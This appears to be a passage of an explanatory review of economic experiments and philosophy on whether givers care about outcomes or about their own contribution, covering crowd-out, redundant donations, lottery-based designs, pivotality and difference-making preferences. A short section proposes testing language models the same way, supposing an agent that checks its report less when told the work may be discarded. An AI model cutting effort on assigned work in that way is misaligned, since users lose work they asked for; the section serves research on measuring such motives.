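These figures overstate the altruism she has shown. Anyone who gives nothing the second time gets a γ of one half, because the formula can't distinguish weights below that level. Chan and colleagues therefore count only the part of γ above one half, and double both figures so that each can range from 0 to 1. Her warm-glow score becomes 2/13 and her altruism score 3/13. Her final score is altruism's share of the two combined, which is 0.6. Someone who gave 50 points and then 10 would score 0.27.

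The researchers could calculate this score for only 171 of the 357 participants. It has no definite value for non-donors, and the formula doesn't apply to people who gave everything, because they might have given more if they'd had more. That excludes many of the most generous participants, including 59% of the women and 38% of the men. Among the 171, 27% scored 0 and 12% scored 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between.

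Participants also said what had mattered most to them the last time they gave to charity. Those who chose "the total amount given by everyone" scored higher than the other participants, which Chan and colleagues take as support for their measure. But their scores did not differ reliably from those of people who chose "the amount that you personally gave," which is the most direct comparison of the two motives. Either the score or the question may be flawed, and people's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence in any case.

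How much others have already given affects what any of these experiments can detect, so Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured people's responses at two levels. In their study of books for children after house fires, no other donor was buying books for the child, so the researchers controlled everything the child would receive apart from the participant's gift. They moved $6 from the participant's budget to the child's. A pure altruist should then give $6 less, which economists call complete *crowd-out*. When the move raised the amount from others from $4 to $10, participants cut their gifts by 97% of the $6, which is statistically indistinguishable from pure altruism. When it raised the amount from $28 to $34, they cut their gifts by only 82% of the $6. As others give more, another dollar for the child matters less and warm glow makes up more of the remaining reason to give. Measuring crowd-out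 at only one level can therefore mislead. For instance, a crowd-out of 80% when others give $10 fits someone who weights altruism four times as heavily as warm glow, but it also fits someone who weights warm glow almost eight times as heavily as altruism. The researchers used the full set of choices to estimate an average weight of 0.59 on the child's total and 0.02 on the participant's own gift.

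That seems to conflict with Crumpler and Grossman, whose students gave away a fifth of their money even though their gifts didn't change what the charity received. The causes may explain some of the difference, since a particular child who has just lost a home is likely to arouse more concern than a large charity does. The designs also differ. In Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, concern for the outcome gave students no reason to donate, so any warm glow they felt could show in their giving. In Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' experiment, both motives could affect giving, and warm glow was weak by comparison for most people.

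### Donated effort

People give work as well as money. Some take lower pay to work for a cause, and others stay late without pay. Like Crumpler and Grossman's experimenter, their employer may be able to contribute less whenever the worker contributes more.

In the economist Patrick Francois's *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*, employees in fields such as childcare and medicine care about the service and will do more than their job requires, but only if they believe the extra work affects how much service people finally get. Suppose a nurse in a care home stays an unpaid hour to sit with the residents. If the owner responds by cutting an hour of someone else's paid time, the residents get the same care as before, and the nurse has donated an hour's wages to the owner. If she had gone home, the owner would have had to cover the hour, so her extra effort is redundant, and she has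 no reason to make it if she cares only about the residents.

A promise not to cut the paid hour would solve this, but it is hard to believe from an owner who would profit from breaking it. Francois argues that nonprofit status makes the promise credible, because the managers don't keep the savings and don't answer to owners who would. Francois (2000) makes a related case for government agencies in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*.

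The argument depends on the nurse caring about outcomes. If she instead values being the one who sits with the residents, she will stay whether or not the owner cuts the other hour, and a profit-making home can benefit from her motive as easily as a charity can. Governments deciding whether to contract out public services therefore have a practical reason to find out which motive their workers have.

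Taking a job can be redundant too. Francois (2007), in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a university department that needs a head. Most professors would rather do research and would be happy for a capable colleague to take the post. Suppose a professor values a well-run department at 10, a department with no head at 4, and a badly run one at 0, and that doing the job would cost her 3. If an equally good colleague would otherwise take it, volunteering leaves her 3 worse off. If nobody would, she gains 3. If the only other candidate is someone who wants the title and will neglect the work, she gains 7.

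Francois therefore concludes that supervision could remove the conscientious professor's reason to volunteer. If the university could ensure that any head did the job properly, the department would do equally well under anyone. Paying for performance can have the same effect, and may leave an organization with less output even when the scheme costs nothing and works perfectly. High pay can also be a mistake because it attracts people who want the money. Francois also discusses a model by Engers and Gans of academics who review papers for journals without pay. A reviewer who thinks the next person would probably refuse has a reason to accept, and a large fee would remove that reason by making the next person likely to accept.

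In these models, everyone who cares about the service has only outcome concern. Francois says that real workers probably have both motives, and a professor who still wants the post when an able colleague has offered to take it must have some other reason. That reason could be contribution concern, but it could equally be status.

### Typing for charity

Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Disentangling the Sources of Pro-social Behavior in the Workplace*, studied the question in a real job. They hired 71 students to type tables of numbers into a spreadsheet, in two one-hour sessions about two weeks apart. The students did not know they were in an experiment. For each session they earned £10 plus 10p for every table they finished.

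In the second session, Tonin and Vlassopoulos assigned the students at random to three groups. A control group of 19 worked on the same terms as before. For another 26 students, the researchers also gave 30p per table to a charity of the student's choice and then topped up the donation to £15, so typing faster did not change how much the charity received. For the remaining 26, they gave 30p per table with no top-up, so each table increased the donation. If the top-up group worked harder than the control group, that would indicate a motive tied to the student's own contribution. Any further effort in the group without a top-up would indicate concern for the outcome.

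Everyone typed faster the second time, presumably because of practice. Output rose by an average of 12% in the control group and 15% in both of the others. The gain from the redundant donation was about 8 percentage points when measured by medians, which are less affected by a few unusual students. Making the donation depend on output did not increase this gain. Women accounted for the whole effect. Their output rose by 12% in the control group, 21% with the top-up and 19% without it, while men's rose by 12%, 10% and 10%. Each group had only eight to fifteen people of either sex, so the difference between women and men needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

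This experiment is less open to the objection about saving the experimenter money. In the top-up group, the researchers paid the full £15 however much the student typed, and each extra table cost them 10p in wages. Students could still have worked harder out of gratitude to an employer who gave to charity. Tonin and Vlassopoulos think this effect must be small, because only a student who cared about the charity would be grateful for the donation.

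Gratitude may still have affected the comparison between the two donation groups. Students typed about 32 tables, so their charities got just under £10 without the top-up and £15 with it. If the larger donation inspired more gratitude, it could have raised effort in the top-up group enough to hide some of the other group's concern for outcomes.

The finding of no concern for outcomes is also imprecise. The margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 6 percentage points, not much smaller than the one Tonin and Vlassopoulos attribute to warm glow. A student could also care about the charity's work and reasonably decide that another 30p would do too little good at a large charity to be worth typing faster for.

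### Surplus blood

Outside experiments, the best-known case of surplus help is blood donation after a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people across the United States lined up to give blood. Few of the injured needed transfusions, and blood centers ended up with hundreds of thousands more units than usual. Red blood cells keep for only about six weeks, so the centers threw away much of the surplus. Some of these donations may have done slight harm, because donors must wait eight weeks before giving again and could not have given if a shortage had occurred in that time.

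Someone who joined a queue on the first afternoon had no way of knowing how many survivors there would be, and officials and blood banks were asking for donors. Given what she knew, her donation could well have saved a life, so it doesn't show that she mainly wanted to take part. Crumpler and Grossman's students, by contrast, had read that their gifts would add nothing, and most had passed a test on it. A donor who came a week later, having heard that the blood banks were full, would be more like these students, though even she might have doubted the reports or thought that her blood would go to an ordinary patient.

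A blood service could instead test donors' motives by telling them when it needs their help. It could invite past donors to join a registry and alert members when supplies ran short. If the invited donors then gave more blood than a comparison group during shortages, but no more at other times, that would point to concern for outcomes. Donors who only wanted to have given blood would have little reason to wait for a shortage.

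Such a registry would inform people, but joining it would also be a kind of promise, and someone who has promised to help in a shortage may come out of duty when called. To separate surplus help from mistaken help, a blood bank could tell some donors at the door that it had all the blood it could use and offer them an appointment in two months. If donors understood this and still asked to give that day, concern for outcomes would be a hard way to explain their request, although some of them might just want to avoid a second trip.

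## When the chance of making a difference varies

Many helpers know that their help might be redundant, but few are certain of it. Someone who joins a bone marrow registry will probably never match a patient, and an official who refuses a bribe may suspect that a colleague will take it. Researchers can reproduce this uncertainty by keeping the act the same and varying the chance that it affects anything.

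The prediction from outcome concern then depends on whether the person still pays when the act has no effect. A donor who gets her money back has no reason to change her gift, however small the chance that it goes through. A donor who pays either way gets less for her money as the chance falls, so she should become less willing to give. Economists have run experiments of both kinds.

### Envelopes and a shredder

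In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) looked for duty-based (deontological) motives. Participants in Zurich each had 20 Swiss francs and could give any part to Doctors Without Borders. They marked the amount on paper and sealed it in an envelope. A numbered wheel then determined whether the researchers opened the envelope and carried out the decision or shredded it unread. If the envelope was shredded, the charity received an amount fixed in advance and the participant kept the rest. Participants knew the odds before they decided and had watched a demonstration of the wheel and the shredder.

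Let ω be the participant's money, d the gift she writes down, κ the fixed amount and π the chance that her decision takes effect. If she cares only about how much she and the charity end up with, her expected utility is

π u(ω − d, d) + (1 − π) u(ω − κ, κ)

Her choice of d affects only the first term, and π multiplies that whole term. Halving π therefore halves both the expected good and the expected cost of giving another franc, so the gift that is best when π is 1 is also best when π is ½ or 1/100.

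Suppose that she also cares about the decision itself, and that choosing d is worth b(d) to her. Her expected utility becomes

π u(ω − d, d) + (1 − π) u(ω − κ, κ) + b(d)

Here π does not multiply b(d), because she has made the decision even if nobody ever reads it. She raises her gift until the net cost of another franc, multiplied by π, equals what that franc adds to b. When π falls, the cost shrinks and the addition to b does not, so she gives more. (If her sense of duty called for a smaller gift than she would otherwise make, she would give less.)

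Ana, Ben and the impure altruist from the earlier examples, with $40 each, all give $20 when their gifts are certain to go through. If warm glow comes from the decision, their gifts separate as the chance falls:

| Chance that the gift goes through | Ana (pure altruist) | Impure altruist | Ben (warm glow only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 50% | $20 | $24 | $27 |
| 10% | $20 | $34 | $36 |

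But Ben might feel the glow only when his money reaches the charity. Then π multiplies everything he cares about, and he gives $20 every time, like Ana. The same is true if he cares about his contribution in the strict sense, because a shredded gift contributes to no result. The method can therefore detect a motive attached to deciding, such as duty or the pleasure of choosing generously, but not a wish to have helped cause a result. Chen and Schonger themselves count warm glow among the consequences of a decision.

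Varying the odds doesn't reveal strict duty either. In Chen and Schonger's description, a purely duty-bound person ranks her options by duty and considers consequences only to break ties. If she believes she must give a tenth, she writes down two francs whatever the odds. Only people who weigh duty against consequences change the amount they give, so someone who always gives the same amount could be a pure altruist, a purely duty-bound person, or someone who gives nothing because she wants the money.

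### What the derivation assumes

The formulas above use expected utility, which often fails to describe how people handle risk. Chen and Schonger's *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022) gives a proof with weaker assumptions. It assumes that the participant can rank all possible gambles consistently and that she never prefers a gamble to one that dominates it by *first-order stochastic dominance*. One gamble dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives her at least as high a chance of getting that outcome or a better one.

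Suppose she writes down five francs rather than two when her decision has an even chance of taking effect. The two gambles lead to the same result if the envelope is shredded, so she must like the result of giving five at least as much as that of giving two. Otherwise she would have picked a dominated gamble. The gamble with five therefore also dominates at every other probability, and she should write down five again. The argument applies even to people who exaggerate small probabilities, as long as they respect dominance.

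It does require her to care about results and not about the fairness of the lottery. She may instead want the charity to receive five francs on average. If the charity gets nothing from a shredded envelope, and her decision has only a 3/16 chance of taking effect, even giving all 20 francs would leave it short of that average, so she gives everything. If the charity gets all 20 francs from a shredded envelope, it already receives more than 16 on average, so she gives nothing. Chen and Schonger used both versions to detect this motive, which would change gifts in opposite directions in the two versions.

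The costs and benefits of a decision must also rise and fall together as the chance that it counts changes. The effort of thinking is an exception, because a participant makes it whether or not her envelope survives. When her decision is unlikely to count, she may not work out what she wants and may instead use a rule of thumb, such as splitting the money evenly.

### Larger gifts at longer odds

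The researchers gave some participants in Zurich a 15/16 chance that their decision would take effect and others a 3/16 chance. Participants with the higher chance gave 25% of their money on average, and those with the lower chance gave 38%. Gifts were larger at the lower probability both when the charity got nothing if the envelope was shredded (40% against 28%) and when it got all the money (34% against 20%), which rules out the explanation that participants were aiming for a particular average donation.

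Shredding also destroyed most of the data, since only 71 of the 264 participants had their envelopes opened. The wheel chose them at random, so they should be typical, but the sample is small. The effect of the odds was significant at the 5% level in a comparison of medians, but only at the 10% level in the main regression.

Chen and Schonger ran a larger version online, in which 902 people could share 50 cents with the Red Cross. Their decisions had a 100%, 67%, 33%, 5% or 1% chance of taking effect. Average gifts rose from 18% of the money at a 100% chance to 27% at a 1% chance. The trend was statistically significant, but the odds explained less than 1% of the variation in gifts. The researchers could see every decision in this version, so participants may have wanted to impress them with a generous gift, which cost almost nothing on average at a 1% chance.

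The time participants took gives some evidence against the rule-of-thumb explanation. In Zurich, they spent about the same time on the decision at both probabilities, and those who took longer did not give less. Online, the researchers could measure only the length of the whole session, which was shorter when the decision was certain to count. If people thought harder about decisions that mattered, those sessions should have been longer. Time is a crude measure of thought, though, because someone can spend a minute on a decision without considering what she would do if it were real.

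Concern for image is harder to exclude. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) shows that people who care about outcomes and also want to look good can be mistaken for strict followers of duty. Making a generous promise that may never come due is an easy way to look generous. Shredding prevents anyone else from seeing the participant's choice, but she may still want to think well of it herself.

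Bénabou and colleagues tested their model by offering about 700 people a choice between money and a €350 donation for tuberculosis treatment, enough to save one life on average. Some chose between the donation and €100. Others chose between the donation and each of a series of amounts from zero to €200, knowing that a random draw would select which choice counted. When other people would see and judge the decision, 72% of those given the list of amounts gave up €100 for the donation, compared with 63% of those given the single choice. When nobody could link decisions to names, 48% of the list group and 59% of the single-choice group did so. These differences between the groups were significant only at the 6–7% level.

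The price list changes more than the odds that a decision will count, so the reversal does not contradict the Zurich result. But it shows that people don't always become more generous in private when they are unsure whether their decision will count. Bénabou and colleagues also cite an overview by Charness and colleagues, which found that carrying out only randomly selected decisions had generally ambiguous effects.

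Chen and Schonger see a real-life parallel in bone marrow registries. Bergstrom and colleagues found that people were less likely to join if they came from ethnic groups whose members were more likely to be called on to donate. Joining takes some trouble even if the call never comes, so people who care about outcomes should be more likely to join when their chance of being called is higher. But nobody assigned people their chance of being called, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as how often recruiters approach them. Registered donors can also change their minds when the call comes, whereas participants in Zurich could not.

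### Eight people and eight mice

In a second group of experiments, participants give something up to do the right thing, whether or not it achieves anything. A person is *pivotal* if her choice decides the result, given what everyone else does. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) varied how likely people were to be pivotal by having some decide alone and others in groups.

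The 124 participants who decided alone could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved many of them, but participants learned this only afterwards. Another 128 people were put in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and the members of each group decided simultaneously. Each person who chose to kill got €10, and if even one did, all eight mice died. A participant could therefore save the mice only if the seven others also refused the money.

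Suppose she would need €30 to accept the deaths of eight mice and cares only about whether they live. If she thinks there is an even chance that the others will all refuse, refusing is worth €15 to her, and she turns down the €10. If she thinks the chance is one in four, refusing is worth €7.50, and she takes the money. Someone who refuses to kill on principle turns down the money in both cases.

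When deciding alone, 46.0% of participants took the money, compared with 58.6% in groups. In every group, all the mice died. The increase might have been larger with equal stakes, because each person in a group could save eight mice instead of one.

Participants' beliefs about being pivotal fit this explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) calculated that participants who rated their chance of being pivotal ten percentage points higher were 8.4 points less likely to take the money. Of the 17 who expected everyone else in their group to refuse, only one took the money. About 18% of those who saw no chance of being pivotal still refused. Falk and colleagues estimated from the whole pattern that 13.6% of participants would refuse whatever they expected others to do.

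Participants stated these beliefs just after choosing, so those who had taken the money may have played down their influence to justify their choice. Falk and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, in which people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that supports children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity got €120 if everyone gave up the money and nothing otherwise. People again kept the money more often in groups (58.3%) than alone (39.7%). The researchers also asked 87 outsiders, who had no choice of their own to justify, to predict how likely a group member was to be pivotal. Their average answer was close to that of the participants.

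Both were far too optimistic. At the actual rate of giving, the chance that seven others would all give was 0.22%. Some participants who seemed to act on principle may therefore have acted on a mistaken hope that the others would give. Participants then learned how the first round had ended and unexpectedly got a second. The share of group members who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, but it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

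The clearest evidence comes from 30 groups whose members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, so they knew whether they could still affect the result. About 32% kept the money when the donation was still possible, compared with about 95% once someone had destroyed the donation.

This pattern counts against duty and against any warm glow that comes from making a sacrifice, since both would survive the loss of the donation. It does not separate outcome concern from contribution concern. If the donation is worth V to a participant and having a part in it is worth w, she gives up her €10 when

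p(V + w) > 10

where p is her chance of being pivotal. A donation that never happens leaves nothing to have a part in, so p multiplies w as well as V.

Only 5% or so gave up the money to no effect, whereas more than half of the students in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment made redundant gifts. Those students could give a single dollar, while Falk's participants had to choose between giving up €10 and giving up nothing. The students' money also reached a charity, which may be what they enjoyed about giving. If so, the warm glow of a redundant gift is closer to contribution concern than to a taste for sacrifice.

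A participant may also refuse because they don't want to be one of the people who had the mice killed, even if the mice will die anyway. This is contribution concern applied to a bad result, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from a principle against killing.

### The replacement excuse

Economists call the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" the *replacement excuse*. If the argument is true, it is a sound reason to act for a person who cares only about outcomes. It can also help someone who wants to be paid for the act feel better about taking the money. Both people will behave alike when a replacement is available.

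Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied when people act on this argument. They ran a series of experiments on a common market situation, in which a competitor may make a deal if a conscientious trader turns it down. The 2017 working paper reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version more cautiously describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits use of the excuse.

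Someone concerned only with outcomes would use the argument in both situations, because a norm doesn't change what happens to the victim. In an earlier talk on the project, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) described participants who faced a clear norm as acting as if only their own conduct mattered. They may still have cared about the result, since their refusal shows only that something else, such as duty or fear of disapproval, was enough to stop them when they couldn't change it.

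Falk's participants killed a healthy animal for €10 more often in groups than alone, even though doing so might seem to violate a clear norm. This may be because the norm was weaker than it looks, since almost half of the people who decided alone also took the money. Norms may also shift once people have an excuse. In a preregistered study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that replacement excuses changed participants' beliefs about how common selfish behavior was and how acceptable others found it.

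Romagnoli and co-authors found stronger effects of replacement in a market experiment. They compared markets where each person could trade only one unit with markets where people could trade several, so that others could make up for anyone who abstained. Moral restraint disappeared in the multi-unit markets, mainly because of the replacement argument, and changes in norms did not explain it. Participants with market experience also came to underestimate how moral others were, while Falk's participants overestimated it. Someone whose concern for outcomes stays the same could therefore behave well in one experiment and badly in the other because she misjudges the people around her.

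### Telling donors what works

Charities can change how much good donors believe a gift will do by showing them evidence. Karlan and Wood (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, tried this in fundraising letters for Freedom from Hunger, a charity whose work includes small loans to poor women. All the letters told the story of one woman the charity had helped, and some added scientific evidence of the program's impact.

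The evidence did not change the average likelihood of giving or the average gift. But it raised both among people who had previously made large gifts, and it made people who had previously made small gifts less likely to give. Karlan and Wood explain in their 2014 working paper why they had expected this. Donors who care about results should concentrate their money on a few charities, while donors who want a warm glow should spread it over many, so among people of similar income and education, a large gift to one charity is a sign of altruism. Statistics might also interrupt the emotion that prompts warm-glow donors to give.

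The letters do not show that small donors were indifferent to results. A LessWrong post, *The effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving*, quotes the paragraphs that differed. One version described randomized evaluations of the program's effects on business growth, children's health and other outcomes. The other replaced this description with more about Rita, a mother of five whom many lenders would have thought too poor to repay a loan. Small donors who read about the evaluations may have given less often because their letter said less about Rita.

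A donor can respond to evidence only if she reads it, believes it and learns something from it. *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports no significant change among infrequent donors and suggests that they may have been less likely to read the letters. Others may have already assumed that the program worked and so learned nothing new from an evaluation confirming it. A donor who had imagined that her $20 transformed a family's life might even have been disappointed. All of these donors could still care only about the outcome.

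Even a donor who reads and believes the evidence may not change her gift. Suppose Ana learns that her charity does twice as much good per dollar as she thought. Her utility changes from ½ ln x + ½ ln G to ½ ln x + ½ ln 2G. These differ only by a constant, so she still gives $20. Each dollar does more good, but the charity's beneficiaries are also better off to begin with, and for her the two effects cancel exactly.

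If Ana could choose between two charities that serve the same people, one twice as effective as the other, she would give all her money to the more effective one. A donor who enjoys supporting both might keep dividing her gift. Researchers who offered donors this choice could also ask what they believed before and after reading the evidence. This would distinguish donors who ignored the evidence from those who updated their beliefs but gave as before.

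### Adapting the test to a language model

Researchers could study Chen and Schonger's question in a language model by letting it divide a limited budget between its own task and someone else's. They would tell the model the chance that a program will carry out its division, and fix in advance what happens otherwise. They could repeat the choice thousands of times at each probability, starting a new conversation each time, and so avoid the small sample that resulted from shredding in the Zurich experiment.

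The budget would have to matter to the model. If the model loses nothing by being generous, a lower probability can't reduce its expected loss, so a steady answer means little. The researchers also can't easily make the odds credible. Participants in Zurich saw the shredder working, but a model has only the text it is given, and it may treat both the choice and the stated probability as parts of a test.

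A simpler design would vary the chance that anyone uses the agent's work. An agent could be told, before writing a report, the probability that its user will discard the report and use a finished one of equal quality. The agent does the work in either case, so if it has any reason to save effort, an agent concerned with outcomes should check its report less as that probability rises. Constant effort would be hard to interpret, because an agent trained to do every task thoroughly would behave the same way without any attachment to the report.

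## Wanting to make a difference versus wanting things to go well

Someone who tries harder when her help is more likely to matter may still care mainly about her own role. Most of Falk's participants kept their €10 once somebody had destroyed the donation. They may have wanted the charity to have the money, or wanted to be the reason it got the money. A difference-making preference and concern for outcomes lead to much the same response to counterfactual impact, so varying that impact does not tell the two apart.

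### Parfit's miners

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used an imaginary rescue to show how easily people miscount their own impact. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform provide just enough weight to lift them all out. Suppose Nora can either be one of the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she goes, a fifth person will take her place on the platform.

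| | Nora joins the four | Nora saves the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Her share of the lives saved | 25 | 10 |
| The difference she makes | 0 | 10 |
| Total lives saved | 100 | 110 |

If Nora divides credit for saving the hundred miners equally among their rescuers, she counts 25 lives for joining the rescue and only 10 for leaving to save ten other people. So she joins, and the ten die needlessly. The miners would be saved without her, so joining makes no difference, while leaving saves ten lives. In this case, leaving is better both for the difference she makes and for the total number of lives saved.

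Parfit shows that Nora can correct her share by including her effect on everyone else's. If she joins, she gains a share of 25 but takes a share of 25 away from the fifth rescuer, so her corrected share is zero. Now suppose there is no fifth rescuer, so all the miners die if she leaves, and she could save fifty people elsewhere. Her uncorrected share is 25 for joining and 50 for leaving, so by that measure she should leave this time, and fifty more people would die than if she stayed. Her corrected share for joining is her counterfactual impact, which is 100 because she gains 25 and makes possible the other three rescuers' shares of 25 each.

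Each of the other three can say the same, so their individual differences add up to 400 in a rescue that saves 100 people. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* applies this point to charity, where several people may each be responsible for saving the same whole life, because the person would have died if any one of them had acted differently. The inflated total is harmless as long as each person uses her difference only to decide what to do, but it causes trouble if she treats that difference as her share of the credit.

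Researchers could use Parfit's rescue case as a test. If Nora joins the four, she may have miscounted how many lives her choice would save, or she may want to be among the people who saved the miners. Showing her the total number of lives saved under each choice should change her mind if she miscounted, but perhaps not if she wanted to take part.

Parfit did not think that an act matters only through the difference it makes. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither shooter changes whether he dies. Parfit says they act wrongly because their acts together kill him. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that this is inconsistent with what Parfit says about the miners. If taking part counts against the gunmen even though it changes nothing, it should also count in favor of Nora joining the rescue. Eggleston adds that taking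 part could matter without settling what someone should do. Contribution concern may therefore respond to something morally important, but that thing would have to be very important to justify letting ten people die.

### When the two motives agree

Wanting to make a difference seems to avoid Nora's mistake. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) ask whether this desire is the same as wanting the world to be better. They call an agent purely benevolent if she prefers A to B exactly when A is better than B, so her only concern is the outcome. An agent with difference-making preferences prefers A to B when, and because, she makes a bigger difference if A happens than if B does.

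They quickly set aside people who want to be the direct cause, such as a passer-by who jumps into a pond ahead of a better-placed rescuer. The more interesting case is someone who correctly compares what happens if she acts with what happens if she does nothing. Let G(a, s) be how good the world is if she does a and the facts outside her control are s. The difference she makes is

D(a, s) = G(a, s) − G(0, s)

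where 0 stands for doing nothing. If she knows s, then G(0, s) is the same number whatever she chooses, and subtracting it from every option cannot change their order. If she doesn't know s but goes by averages, she subtracts the average of G(0, s) from every option, which doesn't change their order either. Someone who maximizes her expected difference therefore makes the same choices as someone who maximizes the expected good, and no experiment on their choices could tell them apart.

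Someone who wants to make a difference may, however, hope for different things than someone who wants things to go well. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jon, who hears of a landslide in the next town and can join the rescue with almost no sacrifice. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because then he will save more people. Duncan had already noticed the same feature of impact philanthropy, in which the giver gets no enjoyment if the children save themselves.

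Jon's hope looks even stranger if we replace the lives with years of his own life. Suppose one disease would shorten his life by twenty years, of which therapy could recover six, and another would shorten it by three, of which therapy could recover two. Even with therapy, he would die thirteen years earlier from the first disease than from the second, so nobody would hope for the first in order to recover more years.

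But Jon's hope does not affect what he does. If he could make a mild landslide severe, doing so would raise the number of deaths from three to fourteen, so the difference he made would be minus eleven lives. Greaves and colleagues accept that this may make the preference less objectionable, and they base their argument on choices that involve risk.

### A surer difference and a worse prospect

A person is *risk averse* about something if she would rather have a guaranteed amount of it than a gamble with the same average. Greaves and colleagues give the example of Mustafa, who has $1,000 to donate and is considering two good charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good. If he gives everything to one charity, there is a 50% chance that all his money is wasted. Splitting it may reduce that chance to 25%, even if one charity does slightly more good on average.

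Mustafa's choice makes sense if he is risk averse about the difference he makes. It is harder to justify as caution about the state of the world, since his $1,000 accounts for only a tiny part of what happens to the people both charities serve. His case also complicates Karlan and Wood's interpretation of their fundraising letters. They think a donor who spreads her money over many charities probably wants a warm glow, but Mustafa spreads his because he is afraid of having achieved nothing.

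Greaves and colleagues use a coin-toss example to show what is wrong with this kind of caution. This version keeps their numbers but is set at sea. A lifeboat crew will save ten people if the wind holds and nobody if it turns, and both outcomes are equally likely. A volunteer can take a small boat to a second wreck and save ten more people either way. Or she can stand by with a large boat, which will save nobody if the wind holds but 22 people if it turns.

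| Total lives saved | Wind holds | Wind turns |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| She takes the small boat | 20 | 10 |
| She stands by with the large boat | 10 | 22 |

The small boat gives an even chance of 10 or 20 lives saved in total, and the large boat gives an even chance of 10 or 22. The large boat therefore *stochastically dominates* the small one in the sense used in Chen and Schonger's proof, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some (here, 21 and 22). Anyone who cares only about how many people survive should choose the large boat, even if she is very cautious about that number.

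The choice looks quite different if the volunteer cares about how many people she saves herself. With the small boat she saves ten for certain, and with the large boat she has an even chance of saving 22 or nobody. If her satisfaction is the square root of the number she saves, which is a simple way to represent risk aversion, the small boat is worth √10, or about 3.2, and the large boat ½√22, or about 2.3. She therefore takes the small boat, and would switch only if the large boat could save more than 40 people.

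Her calculation leaves out the lifeboat crew. The large boat is useful exactly when the crew fails, so it works like insurance. A person who looks only at her own results sees the large boat as a gamble, but the two options are equally risky for the people in the water, except that the large boat may save two more of them.

### When everyone plays safe

Groups of such people can do even worse. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, here with the numbers multiplied by ten, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe program and a risky one. The safe program saves 20 lives but does harm as bad as losing 5, for a net gain of 15. The risky program has an equal chance of saving 40 lives or none. The two risky programs are linked, so if both men choose them, exactly one will succeed.

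With the same square-root formula, each man values the safe program at √15, or about 3.9, and the risky one at ½√40, or about 3.2. Both choose the safe program, and together they save 30 lives. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved 40 for certain. Greaves and colleagues call this a *collective defeat of goodness*, because both men can see that the other result would have been better. But their choices need not be a mistake by their own preferences, since one of them would have ended up saving nobody, and he would rather have saved his 15.

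Applying the square root to the total instead of each man's own part removes the problem. Rio and Renzo would then each take the risk whatever the other did. They would be just as cautious as before, but about their shared total.

Purely benevolent people also get bad results sometimes. Two friends may each go to the second-best restaurant because each expects the other to be there. A phone call would solve their problem, but it would not help Rio and Renzo, who already know everything relevant. Greaves and colleagues therefore define a strong form of defeat, in which every stable set of choices is certain to produce a worse result than some other set the group could have chosen. A set of choices is stable, or a *Nash equilibrium*, if nobody would prefer to change their own choice while the others keep theirs. They prove that this form of defeat cannot happen to people who have the same beliefs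 and maximize the expected value of the same goal. The set of choices with the best expected result is always stable for them, since nobody can improve on it alone.

A similar problem arises for people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Suppose two people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and the other on red. They can use an urn with equal numbers of each color, where a win saves ten lives, or one with an unknown mixture, where a win saves slightly more than ten. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them will win, so both should choose the unknown mixture to save more lives. But if each dislikes unknown odds about the lives she saves herself, both may choose the urn with equal numbers.

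### Objections and replies

The argument from group results is less secure than the one from stochastic dominance, and Greaves and colleagues concede that it is not entirely conclusive. They admit that two people who care only about the total can also suffer strong defeat if one is more cautious about it than the other. They reply that perhaps one of the two is not truly benevolent, or that the definition should exclude such disagreements. Either reply is possible, but a skeptic could fairly say that they are adjusting the test to fit their conclusion.

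Defenders of difference-making point out that a donor usually knows far more about what her gift will do than about how the world will go. She might use the difference she makes as a practical guide to doing good, much as parents look after their own children partly because they know them best. The guide is most reliable when her luck is unrelated to anyone else's. If the large boat's usefulness depended on a separate coin toss rather than on the wind, there would be a 25% chance that nobody was saved. The small boat would rule that out, and a person who cared only about survivors could reasonably choose it. The guide becomes unreliable for options that work just when other people's efforts fail, as backup help usually does.

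Another objection is that the difference a person makes depends on the baseline of doing nothing, and there may be no natural way to define that baseline. A volunteer halfway through her usual shift could compare her options with going home or with carrying on as normal, and if she is cautious, she will tend to favor whichever she treats as the default. Greaves and colleagues assume a baseline for the sake of argument, but they say that the lack of one would count against the preferences that depend on it.

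Some defenders of the preference for making a difference also deny that it is about oneself. Many people would object if a philanthropist moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to helping farmed insects because of a 1% chance that insects can feel anything. They would say the money was almost certainly wasted, even though neither the money nor the difference was theirs. This seems right about many people, so researchers should not assume that someone who makes a cautious choice wants to have made a difference personally, since they may just dislike long shots in general.

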